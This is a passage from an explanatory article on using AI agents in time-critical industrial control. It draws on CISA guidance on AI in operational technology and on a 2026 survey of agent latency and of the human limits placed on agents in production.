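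Regulators recommend a similar division. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries on using AI in systems that control physical equipment, such as power plants and waterworks. Because language models can invent information, it advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems.

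CISA also warns that AI may be too slow for some control tasks. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, testing on separate equipment before the real plant, and setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control. It cautions that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. At the tank, there may be no time for human approval, so conventional automation has to handle the urgent decisions.

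Unlike the standard, the guidance does not specify an acceptable failure rate. The plant's operators would have to set the thresholds from their own hazard analysis and tests.

### Where agents already work

Most agents in use avoid urgent decisions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Only about 27 developers answered the question about delay. Of these, 14.8 percent (roughly four people) called it a critical obstacle to deployment, and 59.3 percent (roughly 16) called it a marginal one, meaning that the speed was not ideal but good enough.

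The researchers suspect that delay caused so little trouble because most of the agents did not work in real time and many served their companies' own staff. Of the 20 systems discussed in interviews, 15 could work in the background and five had to respond immediately. In the survey, 66 percent of developers could accept answers that took minutes or longer. An agent that prepares an insurance request in five minutes is still useful if a person would need an hour. But delay was a continuing problem for two teams building voice agents.

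The survey provides little evidence about whether slow agents would be safe in urgent work. It covered systems that had reached users, so a project that failed because its agent was too slow would not appear in the results. The participants also came largely from the researchers' professional networks.

Developers kept these agents reliable mainly by restricting them. In 68 percent of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents could only read data, and others had to test their changes in an isolated copy of the system first. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no formal set of test tasks and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions. That can be reasonable when an expert reviews each result and mistakes are easy to reverse, but it would not provide the evidence needed for the tank.
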